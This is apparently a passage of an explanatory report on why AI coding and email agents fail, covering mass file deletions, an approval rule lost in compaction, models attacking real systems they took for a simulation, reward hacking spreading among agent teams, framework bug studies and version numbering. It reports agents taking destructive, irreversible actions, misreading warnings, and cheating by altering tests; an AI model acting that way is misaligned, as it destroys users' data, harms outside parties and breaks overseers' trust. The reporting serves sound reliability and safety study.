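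According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, the deletion came from a cleanup script that the agent had written itself. A permission rule that blocks deletion commands may check only the command that runs the script and miss the deletions inside it. A person asked to approve that command would have to read the script and know about the junctions to spot the danger. The script deleted about 540 files a second for 103 seconds, too fast for anyone watching to limit the damage.

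The model failed to check where the folders led, a mistake human programmers also make. The mirror made this mistake dangerous because it was a test copy full of links to live files. The project's Git repository was on the same machine. The agent's script destroyed the stored contents of earlier versions but left the index, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

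All of this comes from one Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared. The account is detailed and its numbers are consistent, but the published reports include no confirmation from Anthropic or any other outside party.

Other users describe cases where the agent chose the right folder to delete but the command deleted files elsewhere. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a report on Cursor's user forum, the agent tried to remove one folder on drive D. The folder's path ended in a backslash just before the closing quotation mark. Windows read the two characters together as part of the name, so the path didn't end where it should have, and the command started deleting from the top of the drive. It ran in a quiet mode that reports only failures, so most of the deletions produced no message.

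The error messages that did appear named folders far outside the target, which should have been a warning, but the agent treated them as harmless leftovers from a cleanup. The quoting fault may have come from the harness as much as from the model, but misreading the error messages was the model's mistake. *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* reports the same kind of fault while the agent was removing an add-on for an image-generation program. The command also bypassed the Recycle Bin, so the user could not simply restore the files.

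OpenAI's forum has similar reports about Codex. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a command to delete a small temporary folder passed through two command interpreters. The user thinks the folder's name got lost on the way, leaving the command to delete the whole workspace. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user reports asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in one project, after which it removed some 700 GB from the main drive. The user noticed only when errors about protected system files appeared. Another user in that thread lost about 240 GB after asking Codex to move some downloaded source code to a drive with more space.

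These accounts all come from the victims, as do most of the diagnoses. The mechanism is more believable because several people independently described similar faults, but their accounts don't show how common it is.

Undoing a mistake is risky for the same reason that cleaning up is. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that deleted a user's home directory to reverse an earlier error, having mistaken the directory for a temporary backup.

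Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the harness had automatically switched to an older model, Opus 4.8, shortly before the deletion. The switch may have contributed, in which case the developer's experience with the newer model was no guide to what the older one would do.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, a task that involved no programming, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (November 2026). The news reports rely on Baude's own account, which he published as a warning to others. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, dates the deletion to 4 November and says the files were recovered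 from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

Baude's request was harmless, but an agent with write access to a year of notes can delete all of them, whether it is asked to renumber pages or rewrite the course.

### Losing an instruction in a long session

Compaction, which shortens a long conversation, can drop an instruction, and the model then carries on without it. Short trials may never produce this failure.

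Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described such a case on X in February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing without approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, which by Yue's account dropped the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

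The diagnosis is Yue's own, but it fits how harnesses work. On this account, it is hard to blame the model, which cannot follow an instruction that is no longer in its prompt. The approval requirement was vulnerable because it existed only in the conversation. A permission setting in the harness would have survived compaction, because the harness doesn't summarise its own settings. The weeks of success on the test inbox were evidence that the agent judged emails well, but they could not reveal a fault that appears only when the conversation gets long.

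### Mistaking a real system for a simulation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) blames the models' behaviour as well as the configuration. The models came across evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic was assessing its own models, though the assessment is critical of them.

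The configuration mistake made the intrusions possible. Without a connection to the outside, the same models with the same false belief would have attacked only the practice targets. But believing they were in a simulation removed a reason for caution when they needed it. An agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation can harm people who never agreed to take part. The opposite mistake is much less serious, since the agent may waste a test by stopping to ask.

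Ordinary owners create a milder version of this problem whenever they tell an agent that it is working on a test copy. They may be wrong, as the developer whose mirror contained links to live files partly was. An agent that is sure it is working on a copy has no reason to look for such links.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Owners increasingly run agents in teams, where the agents read each other's output. Sumer Vaid studied the consequences in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026). Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without achieving its purpose, such as by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, and registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

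Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to reduce cheating, so the example itself seems to matter more than the reward. The agents also kept cheating in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In a team, this can leave most jobs free of cheating while several agents cheat on the rest. Suppose ten agents each have a 2% chance of cheating on their own. If they work separately, an average of 0.2 agents cheat per job. Now suppose they can all see one another's work, and once one agent cheats, each of the other nine has a 44% chance of following. There is still an 82% chance that nobody cheats. In the other 18% of jobs, about five of the ten agents cheat, which raises the average across all jobs to about 0.9.

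The 44% comes from Vaid's networks and may be quite different in an owner's team, so the calculation shows only the pattern. That pattern still undermines the common safeguard of having several agents check one another's work, because their agreement is good evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. The model's error here is imitating the cheat, and the design fault is letting every agent see an unverified result as an example of acceptable work.

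Vaid's results come from experiments rather than accidents in ordinary use. This is a weakness if the tasks made cheating unusually easy, but unlike the other cases, the results include how many agents did not cheat.

### What incident collections can and cannot show

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is one of several organisations that collect reports of harm from AI. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, shows how such records can mislead. Software generated the summary and the explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The entry lists real estate among the affected industries, although PocketOS serves car rental companies. It reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but its summary omits Railway's statement that it restored the data. Anyone who used the entry to count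 incidents by industry or severity would repeat these errors.

Some entries in incident collections may not be agent failures. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edit was gone and postponed the premiere from November to 2027. But Gil reports that TV4's investigation attributed the loss to "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI". A backup had failed, but the raw footage survived.

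TV4 and Mastiff have reasons to prefer some explanations over others, and the unnamed sources may too. No log has been published, so outsiders can't determine what happened, and the case shouldn't count as an established agent failure. It spread as one anyway. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) presented the claim as disputed from the start, but Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, told it as fact, even though the subheading gave TV4's explanation of human error. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported the denial a few days later. A collection that takes its cases from the news could easily have recorded the original claim and missed the denial.

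Even a perfectly accurate collection of incidents would not include the total number of agent runs. If it recorded 10 mass deletions one year and 30 the next, the rate per run would have tripled if the number of runs stayed the same, but fallen by 70% if the number of runs grew tenfold. Products can't be compared without that number either. Claude appears in many of the cases above, which could mean that it is less reliable, that more programmers use it, or that its apologies attract press coverage.

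Better usage data only partly helps in estimating how often agents fail. Anthropic's study of tool calls counted the ones that looked irreversible but did not determine how many of those were mistakes. Incident collections include some of the failures, but not the total number of actions agents took.

More damaging failures are also more likely to be publicized. Suppose agents make 1,000 mistaken deletions, 900 affecting users with good backups and 100 affecting users without them. If 1% of the first group and 30% of the second make the news, the public sees 9 cases with good backups and 30 without. Users without good backups would then account for about three-quarters of the published cases but only a tenth of all the deletions. The published cases can show that poor backups make deletions worse, but not how often deletions happen to people with good ones. Near misses, such as a deletion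 command that failed because the agent lacked permission, hardly ever become public.

Incident reports can show that a failure is possible, but they can't show how often it happens. One well-documented case is enough to establish that an agent may pick up a stray credential and use it, and an owner with a similar setup can then test for it. For example, the owner could leave a harmless dummy token near the agent's work, give the agent a task that its own credentials don't allow, and repeat the trial fifty times. If the agent used the token in three trials, the owner would have an estimated rate of 6% for that agent in that situation.

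## Defects in agent software

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the agent's work had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, not to the model's weights. Each change affected different users at different times.

One of these changes, made on 26 March, contained a coding error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it in later turns. The change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, so that the session would resume faster. Instead, the error made the harness delete reasoning at every later turn as well (The Decoder, *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*).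 The model had to continue without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Anthropic wrote that this made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The other two changes were deliberate. Anthropic lowered the default for how much the model reasons and added restrictions to the prompt. It made the reasoning setting easier to find, but most users kept the lower default until Anthropic reversed the change in April. Someone who saw only the agent's answers would have had little reason to suspect the harness.

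### Framework bugs, application bugs and task-level failures

Many developers build their agents on a framework, a library of code for calling models, running tools and coordinating several agents. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of problem. A framework bug is a defect in the framework's own code, and it occurs however capable the model is. An application bug is a mistake by the developer using the framework, such as calling one of its functions wrongly. In a task-level failure, all the code works as intended but the agent still misses its goal, for example because the model made something up.

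Suppose an agent is set to email a sales report every Monday, and one week the report doesn't arrive. The framework may have lost the attachment, the developer may have entered the wrong mail server, or the model may have picked the wrong recipient. A better model would help only with the last problem. With a finished product such as Claude Code, the framework and the application come from the same company, so a user can treat both as the harness.

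### What 409 fixed bugs had in common

Zhang, Zhang and Tan studied framework bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. They collected bug reports up to August 2025 that maintainers had closed as completed and that linked to a pull request. More than half of the 820 candidates came from LangChain, so they randomly sampled 100 of its reports to keep it from dominating. They read the resulting 501 reports and kept the 409 whose pull requests fixed the framework's core.

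The researchers divide a framework into five layers and count documentation separately:

| Part | What it does | Share of bugs | Fixes with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Builds requests to the model and interprets its replies | 25% | 47% |
| Orchestration | Defines the agents and the order of their work | 20% | 66% |
| Action | Runs tools and code | 15% | 61% |
| Knowledge | Keeps memory, state and documents | 14% | 45% |
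| Infrastructure | Runs the basic loop, passes messages and writes logs | 13% | 31% |
| Documentation | Explains how to use the framework | 13% | 0% |

Ordinary programming faults caused 52% of the bugs. The most common of these was an unhandled case, such as a script in a language the framework didn't support. Agent-specific faults caused another 22%. Just over half of those were mismatches between the framework and a model, and the rest were errors in what the framework sent to the agents or in how it coordinated them. Wrong documentation accounted for 12%, problems with other software or the operating environment for 11%, and misuse for 3%.

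A large share of agent bugs are mistakes that programmers have made for decades, and established methods can find many of them. Similarly, Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026) found in *SelfHeal* that only 5–7% of the fixes for 930 agent bugs changed a prompt.

Finished products have a similar mix. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 closed bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and attributed only 10% to the model's logic and behaviour. The model may cause a larger share of failures than that, because the study generally didn't count an isolated wrong answer as a bug and, according to the paper, users rarely report one.

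### Two examples from the code

A system message gives a model standing instructions, separate from the user's request. In the first example, AutoGen allowed several system messages in one request, but Google's Gemini models responded only to the last. If the first message had said "never email customers" and the second had described the layout of a report, the model would have followed the layout and ignored the ban, with no error message. The repair checks whether the model's name starts with "gemini-" and, if so, merges the system messages into one before sending them. Anthropic's models reject a request with several system messages, which is inconvenient but alerts the developer to the problem.

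The second defect involved LangChain and Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Models often send a reply in pieces as they generate it, and the framework has to join them. Qwen3 generated a request to search for the word "test" in two pieces. The first contained the tool's name, an identification number and the beginning of the request. The second piece contained the rest of the request but no name or identification number, and its position number didn't match the first piece's. LangChain failed to join them, so it had no complete tool call to run, even though the tool and search term were correct. The maintainers added a rule for joining pieces that lack a name and identification number.

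In SmolAgents, one wrong word in a manager agent's prompt stopped it from delegating work. The prompt listed "request" as the only argument the manager could give to a team member, but the code required "task", so models that followed the prompt more closely failed more consistently.

### Do the same bugs recur elsewhere?

Zhang, Zhang and Tan checked for 35 of the bugs in the latest versions of the other frameworks. They searched for existing reports and, where they found none, adapted the code that triggered the bug to the other framework. Sixteen of the 35 bugs (46%) appeared in at least one other framework, for a total of 29 matches. Four matches were existing reports of essentially the same bug, 11 were bugs the researchers triggered with adapted code, and 14 were looser variants with the same pattern of failure in a different component or context.

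The 46% is probably higher than it would be for bugs in general, because the researchers deliberately chose part of the sample from bugs in features that all the frameworks share. Nearly half of the matches are also only variants. Still, developers can turn a bug report for one framework into tests for another with little effort. One AutoGen bug left data out of a log, and a test adapted from it showed that LangChain lost the details of tool calls when it saved a chat history. LangChain's maintainers acknowledged the problem, but instead of fixing it they recommended moving to a newer memory system.

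### Why quiet symptoms matter most

Of the 409 bugs, 54% caused crashes or error messages, 11% prevented the framework from starting, and 10% produced wrong output. A crash can waste a night's work or leave a job half done, but the owner will know about it in the morning.

Three rarer symptoms are more dangerous in an unattended run because nothing draws attention to them. The framework ran steps in the wrong order or stopped early in 5% of the bugs, ignored a user's settings in 3%, and kept incomplete or incorrect logs in 3%. These three symptoms account for 46 bugs in total.

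A LangChain user set a program to run on four GPUs, but the framework ran everything on the CPU without a warning. That fault only slowed the program. The same kind of fault in a spending limit or a list of forbidden folders would remove a safeguard, and the configuration file would still look correct. An owner can find such a fault by asking the agent to do something harmless that the settings forbid and checking whether the harness blocks it.

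Running steps in the wrong order does the most harm when one step protects against another, such as a backup before a deletion. Stopping early is easier to miss. One AutoGen workflow that contained loops ended before any agent had started work, and a job like that can look finished until somebody checks the results. Incomplete logs make all other faults harder to investigate. AutoGen's record of a call to the model left out the tools the model could choose from, so when an agent used the wrong tool, nobody could tell from the record whether the right one had been available.

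Agents are poor at noticing when an outside service fails without an error message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested seven open models on tasks with such failures. On one set of tasks, the models still gave a wrong answer 70% of the time when the harness detected the problem and warned them. When the harness instead withheld any answer that an exact check proved wrong, the rate fell to 1.7%. Almost all the other answers then stated that the value could not be determined, which is much better in an unattended run than a wrong number.

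### How well developers test the harness

When developers fix a bug, they can add a test that fails with the old code and passes with the new, then run it after every later change to check whether the bug has come back. Only 44% of the 409 fixes included a test. That figure is slightly unfair to the developers because it counts 54 documentation bugs, none of which had a test; without them it is 51%. *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate, 47%, in a separate set of harness bugs.

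The layer that connects to the model had the most bugs, and only 47% of its fixes included a test. The share was lower for infrastructure, at 31%, but infrastructure had about half as many bugs. Tests for the model layer are harder to write because they have to imitate an outside model whose replies vary.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how thoroughly ten open-source agents were tested, focusing on code that depends on the model's output. On average, the tests ran only 44% of the lines in that code. When the researchers inserted artificial faults, the tests caught 34% of them. Results varied widely between projects. The tests of RD-Agent, a research agent, caught 4% of the faults, OpenClaw's caught 53%, and those of Kimi Code, a programming agent, caught 71%. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable tools for imitating model replies, so poor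 testing is avoidable.

Xiong and colleagues also examined 700 points where the code makes a decision based on model output. Tests tried every outcome for half of the decisions that enforce a policy, but for only 18% of those that handle recovery from errors and 14% of those that coordinate the agent's work. The first figure is encouraging for permission rules, although the sample contained only 30 policy decisions. The low coverage of recovery and coordination is worrying for unattended runs, because no person is there to step in when either fails.

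Their own test generator found 88 previously unknown bugs in these agents, and developers had confirmed 69 of them. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Browser Use removes passwords and other secrets from its saved history, but the bug made it miss any secret stored in a list inside another list.

Tests that run a job only once can miss another kind of bug. Repeated runs triggered eight of the bugs that Zhang, Zhang and Tan studied. One AutoGen workflow worked the first time, then failed on later requests because information from the first run was still in memory. A test of a nightly job should therefore run it several times without resetting the harness between runs.

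### Bugs that only certain replies trigger

Some bugs appear only when the model replies in a particular way and the harness handles that reply badly. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for these bugs in Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. They filtered 32,373 issues opened up to April 2026 for bugs that involved a call to the model and had enough discussion to analyse. Of the 3,037 that remained, 255 (8.4%) depended on a specific reply.

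| Symptom | Codex | Gemini CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 56 | 33 | 5 | 14 | 108 |
| Crash | 2 | 23 | 37 | 9 | 71 |
| Error message in place of output | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Endless retries | 11 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| Hang | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In a silent error, the agent seems to work normally but the result is wrong. Two reports about Codex describe silent errors that could stall an overnight job. In one, compaction left the agent's edits out of the shortened history, so the agent drew up a new plan and waited for the user. In the other, the agent wrote that it was continuing and would report back when it finished, but its turn had already ended.

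The most common triggers were a model ignoring its instructions (67 bugs), giving a tool an unexpected value (62) and replying in a format the harness couldn't process (49). Even a reasonable reply can trigger a bug. In Gemini CLI, a model wrote a description of a code change and used backticks, the punctuation marks programmers put around code. The harness passed the description to a command interpreter, which treats text between backticks as a command, so the text inside them disappeared from the description.

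How the harness handles a reply also determines what the user sees. An unexpected value usually crashed LangChain, often made Gemini CLI retry repeatedly, and usually made CrewAI show a raw error message. A crash may be the best of these outcomes for an unattended run, since repeated attempts cost money and can fill the conversation with useless text.

Only 62 of the 255 issues ended with a merged fix to the harness. In another 39, developers attributed the problem to the model. One user reported that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file, and suggested that the harness check whether a file had changed before editing it. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem needed solving "at the model level". Users may have to wait for a new model to fix such a bug, and a new model can also expose bugs that the old one never triggered.

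### Why a model update can break an unchanged harness

Developers write parsers for the replies they expect from a model. LangChain once prompted a model to answer YES or NO, and the model returned "Not relevant (NO)". The meaning was clear, but the parser accepted only YES or NO alone until the maintainers made it more tolerant.

Suppose a harness with the same strict rule asks 200 yes-or-no questions a night. If the old model adds extra words to one answer in 10,000, the harness fails about once in 50 nights. A new model that tends to explain its answers might add extra words to 3% of them, causing six failures a night. The harness's code and version number haven't changed, and it always had the fault, but the old model rarely triggered it.

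This risk seems greater when the model and the harness come from different companies. Format conflicts caused 39 of the 83 bugs that Chen and colleagues found in LangChain and CrewAI, which people use with many different models, but only 10 of the 172 in Codex and Gemini CLI. Chen and colleagues suggest the difference arises because OpenAI and Google design their harnesses and models to fit each other.

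*Ecdysis* (2026), a paper on improving harnesses automatically, warns that changes made to work around one model's weaknesses can fit that model too closely. A workaround that helped the old model may then hinder the new one. Owners should therefore repeat their tests after a model update, even if they haven't changed the harness.

### Why crashes dominate the counts

The share of silent failures differs between the studies, largely because their samples contain different bugs. Silent errors make up 42% of the sample in Chen and colleagues' study. Among the 409 framework bugs, wrong output, wrong internal states and the three quiet symptoms add up to about 28%.

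*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figures for silent failures. The study analysed 1,268 posts and pieces of code from Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), GitHub and the forums of Hugging Face (a site for sharing models). On GitHub, it left out the frameworks' own repositories to focus on mistakes in the agents that people build with them. Crashes accounted for 61% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 47% on GitHub, while silent failures accounted for only 1.6% and 5.6%. However, the study counts a failure as silent only if the task fails without any record of the failure. Adding incorrect output brings the share to about a fifth on both sites.

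People ask for help on Stack Overflow when something visibly stops them, so crashes are naturally common there. The sample of 409 bugs is filtered more strictly, because it includes only problems that somebody noticed, reported and got fixed. Zhang, Zhang and Tan acknowledge that their data exclude silent and unreported failures. In their sample, crashes outnumber the three quiet symptoms by almost five to one. If a crash is five times as likely as a quiet fault to be noticed, reported and fixed, the two are about equally common in the software itself.

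Like incident collections, these bug counts can't be converted into failure rates, because no study recorded how many runs went well. AutoGen's 146 bugs and LangGraph's 17 therefore don't show which framework is more reliable.

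## What a version number says about maturity

A young harness's version number, like its bug count, is a poor guide to its reliability. OpenAI has released Codex under numbers such as 0.79.0 and 0.80.0, Claude Code reached 2.1.101 in April 2026, and OpenClaw's releases have numbers like 2026.5.6. Ranked by these numbers, Codex would come last and OpenClaw would come first by a wide margin, because OpenClaw uses a date as its version number. The numbers for Codex and Claude Code indicate very little about how well those agents work.

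### Semantic and date-based versions

Many projects use semantic versioning, in which a number has the form major.minor.patch. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* requires developers to raise the patch number for bug fixes, the minor number for new features compatible with existing uses, and the major number for breaking changes. A breaking change is an incompatible change to the commands, functions or settings through which people and other programs use the software. If a harness goes from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3, a script that starts it every night should still work. If it goes to 2.0.0, the owner should check whether the script uses anything the developers removed or renamed.

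The Semantic Versioning specification reserves versions below 1.0.0 for initial development, when "anything MAY change at any time". Developers can also add a pre-release label, as in 1.0.0-beta, to warn that a version is unstable and may lack the compatibility intended for the finished release. Developers who release version 1.0.0 or later without such a label promise only a stable interface. An agent can keep the same commands and settings from one release to the next and still make serious mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder.

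Date-based version numbers don't provide even that assurance. Ubuntu 26.04, for example, is the operating system's April 2026 release. CalVer's *Calendar Versioning*, a guide to the practice, explains that date-based numbers, by design, don't show whether a release contains breaking changes, and recommends communicating those changes through a changelog and a written policy. OpenClaw's numbers begin with the year and month, but the last part isn't always the day. OpenClaw's *Release and CI* (2026) dates version 2026.7.1 to 13 July.

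Creative Commons (2022) stopped using date-based version numbers for its software partly because many users expect the first number to show how serious a change is. OpenClaw also numbers its releases by date, and the release notes *npm openclaw 2026.2.25* list a breaking change. The agent's periodic "heartbeat" runs could again send direct messages by default, which 2026.2.24 had blocked, and owners who wanted to keep the block had to set it themselves. Users who expect the first number to show how serious a change is would take this update for a minor bug fix.

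### What an automatic update can bring in

A package manager is a program that installs software together with the libraries it needs. Developers often give it a range of acceptable versions instead of an exact one, most commonly with a caret (^). In npm, the package manager for JavaScript, a caret range accepts any newer version that leaves the leftmost non-zero number unchanged. Yarn, another package manager, follows the same rule and writes a caret range by default when a developer adds a package, according to its *Versions of dependencies*.

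| Range | Oldest version accepted | Accepts versions below |
|---|---|---|
| ^1.2.3 | 1.2.3 | 2.0.0 |
| ^0.3.0 | 0.3.0 | 0.4.0 |
| ^0.0.2 | 0.0.2 | 0.0.3 |
| ~1.2.3 | 1.2.3 | 1.3.0 |
| ^2026.5.5 | 2026.5.5 | 2027.0.0 |

The range ^1.2.3 allows updates that add features as well as fix bugs, while ^0.3.0 allows only those the developers have numbered as patches. The second range is more cautious, but the specification lets even 0.3.1 break something. With a date-based number, the caret accepts every release until the end of the year, including any with breaking changes.

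The package manager applies these ranges whenever somebody installs or updates the software, so if a script reinstalls an agent before each nightly run, Tuesday's run may use a different version from Monday's even though nobody edited the script.

### Is software below 1.0 unfinished?

The usual argument against relying on an agent at version 0.80 depends on three weak steps: a number below 1.0 means that the software is unfinished, unfinished software has unstable interfaces, and software with unstable interfaces behaves unreliably.

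*Lost in Zero Space* (Decan and Mens, 2021) compared packages above and below version 1.0.0 in four large open-source collections, for the programming languages Rust, JavaScript, PHP and Ruby. The data covered about 1.6 million packages up to the end of 2019. The share still below 1.0.0 was 92% for Rust, 76% for Ruby, 42.5% for JavaScript and 28% for PHP. The Rust share was almost the same among packages with a release in the past year, so abandoned projects don't explain why it is so high.

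Fewer than one package in ten had ever moved from a version below 1.0.0 to 1.0.0 or higher, and some took years. The JavaScript library style-loader took more than seven years and 54 releases, by which time more than 10,000 other packages depended on it.

A version number often comes from a default setting. In 2014 npm changed its default version for new packages from 0.1.0 to 1.0.0. The share of JavaScript packages below 1.0.0 then fell from 85.5% to 42.5% by the end of 2019, and it's unlikely that this happened because programmers were finishing packages sooner, so a package at 1.0.0 may be just as unfinished as one at 0.1.0.

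Some maintainers keep their projects below 1.0 on purpose. Fu (2025), in *Epoch Semantic Versioning*, describes doing this with several stable, widely used projects to make small breaking changes without the alarm that a new major version causes. Fu came to see this as a waste of the first number and planned to renumber one project, UnoCSS, from 0.65.3 to 65.3.0. Anyone judging UnoCSS by its version number would then think it had matured a great deal, even though the software was the same.

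Decan and Mens have only indirect evidence that many packages below 1.0.0 are mature. They compared packages above and below 1.0.0 on how often developers released them, how many other packages depended on them, and repository features such as the number of contributors. The differences were small or negligible, but the study did not count defects.

One of their results partly supports the usual view. Packages that reached 1.0.0 typically put out releases three to four times as often before that version as after it. This suggests that the software was still changing quickly before 1.0.0, although projects may also slow down with age, whatever their version number.

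### How often interfaces break

Breaking changes are common above 1.0 too. Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, compared successive releases of Java libraries in Maven Central, the main public collection. About 30% of the releases contained at least one breaking change. Minor releases, which shouldn't contain any, had them as often as major ones.

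In *Breaking Bad?* (2021), Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues repeated the study with a more accurate tool and seven more years of data, and left out packages that no other project used. The table shows the share of releases with a breaking change in each study.

| Type of release | Raemaekers and colleagues, data to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, data to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 36% | 62% |
| Minor | 36% | 38% |
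| Patch | 24% | 15% |
| Below 1.0 | Not studied | 27% |
| All | 30% | 22% |

In the newer data, 27% of releases below 1.0 broke compatibility, compared with 21% of all other releases. The version number therefore carries some information, but not much. A minor release of a supposedly stable library was more likely to break compatibility than a release below 1.0.

Ochoa and colleagues conclude that 83.4% of releases complied with semantic versioning. That figure is generous, because they counted every major release and every release below 1.0 as compliant, whatever changed. More reassuringly, they found that breaking changes affected only 7.9% of the projects using these libraries, since most projects didn't use the parts that changed.

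Both studies looked only for changes that stop an already compiled program from linking to the library. Raemaekers and colleagues point out that this underestimates the problem, since a library can also change what it does without changing its interface. Both studies also cover only Java libraries from before 2019, and agent software may well change faster.

### Do unstable interfaces mean unreliable behaviour?

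A broken interface often causes an obvious failure, such as a nightly script that stops because an update removed a command it uses. But an update can also rename a setting that acts as a safeguard. If the harness ignores the old name, the safeguard stops working without warning, as in the framework bugs that disregarded users' settings.

Behaviour can also change while the interface stays the same. *The Semantics of Semantic Versioning?* gives the example of fontconfig, a library for finding fonts, which began to reject empty file names. The change looked harmless because the documentation had never guaranteed that such names would be accepted, but it broke Firefox.

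Spryker, which makes software for online shops, treats stability and freedom from serious bugs as separate matters in its *Semantic Versioning* policy. Its modules below 1.0 may break compatibility from one version to the next, but the company states that they contain no critical bugs that would prevent their use. It doesn't promise the same for performance, so customers still have reason to be careful with these modules.

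### One number for several moving parts

An agent's behaviour depends on its model as well as its harness, so even an accurate version number describes only part of that behaviour. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a report on an agent for live-streamed shopping, writes this dependence as π_θ(a | x, h), the probability that an agent whose model has trained weights θ takes action a, given an input x and a harness state h. The harness state includes the prompts and available tools.

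The version number usually covers the harness's code and the prompts and tools that come with it. Suppose a team runs version 1.4.2 of a harness for a month, during which the provider updates the model once, a colleague edits the standing instructions twice, and an add-on tool updates itself once. The team has used five configurations under one version number, so a month without trouble is evidence about a mixture of them.

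A single release can also change many parts at once. The notes for a pre-release of OpenClaw, *npm openclaw 2026.5.10-beta.5*, list ten outside packages that the developers updated. Five were below version 1.0, and another was a release candidate, a version still in final testing.

The model is the hardest part of an agent to track when it runs on a provider's servers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) warns that providers can change a model's weights, safety rules or serving system while keeping its public name. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Chishti and colleagues note that one of these bugs misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. An agent could therefore have become worse even if its owner had not changed the harness.

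A new model's average score is a poor guide to how well it will do any particular job. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise average accuracy and still make the model fail questions that the old one got right. Suppose an update raises the number of jobs an agent completes from 80 to 86 out of 100 different jobs. The agent might have gained 12 jobs and lost 6 that used to work. The paper tested several ways of predicting which correct answers would be lost, such as the new model's confidence, and none worked best across all tasks and updates.

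Chishti and colleagues also ran a small trial with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Code for logins and database queries worked reliably across models, but output for tasks that required an exact data format did not. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in unrequested data. One database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the researchers think may point to an unannounced change. With only three to five runs per prompt, chance could equally explain it.

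### Updates that made working agents worse

The three changes behind Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 barely showed in its version number. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates the lower reasoning default to 4 March, the reasoning bug to 26 March, and the prompt rule on reply length to 16 April. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April in version 2.1.101 and removed the rule, which had limited how long replies could be, on 20 April in version 2.1.116. It had added the rule between those two releases, so at most the patch number changed at that point.

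The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. An unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The prompt rule showed no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Few owners could detect such a small decline. An owner would need about 2,900 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%. For changes that might make the model's work worse, Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before its full release.

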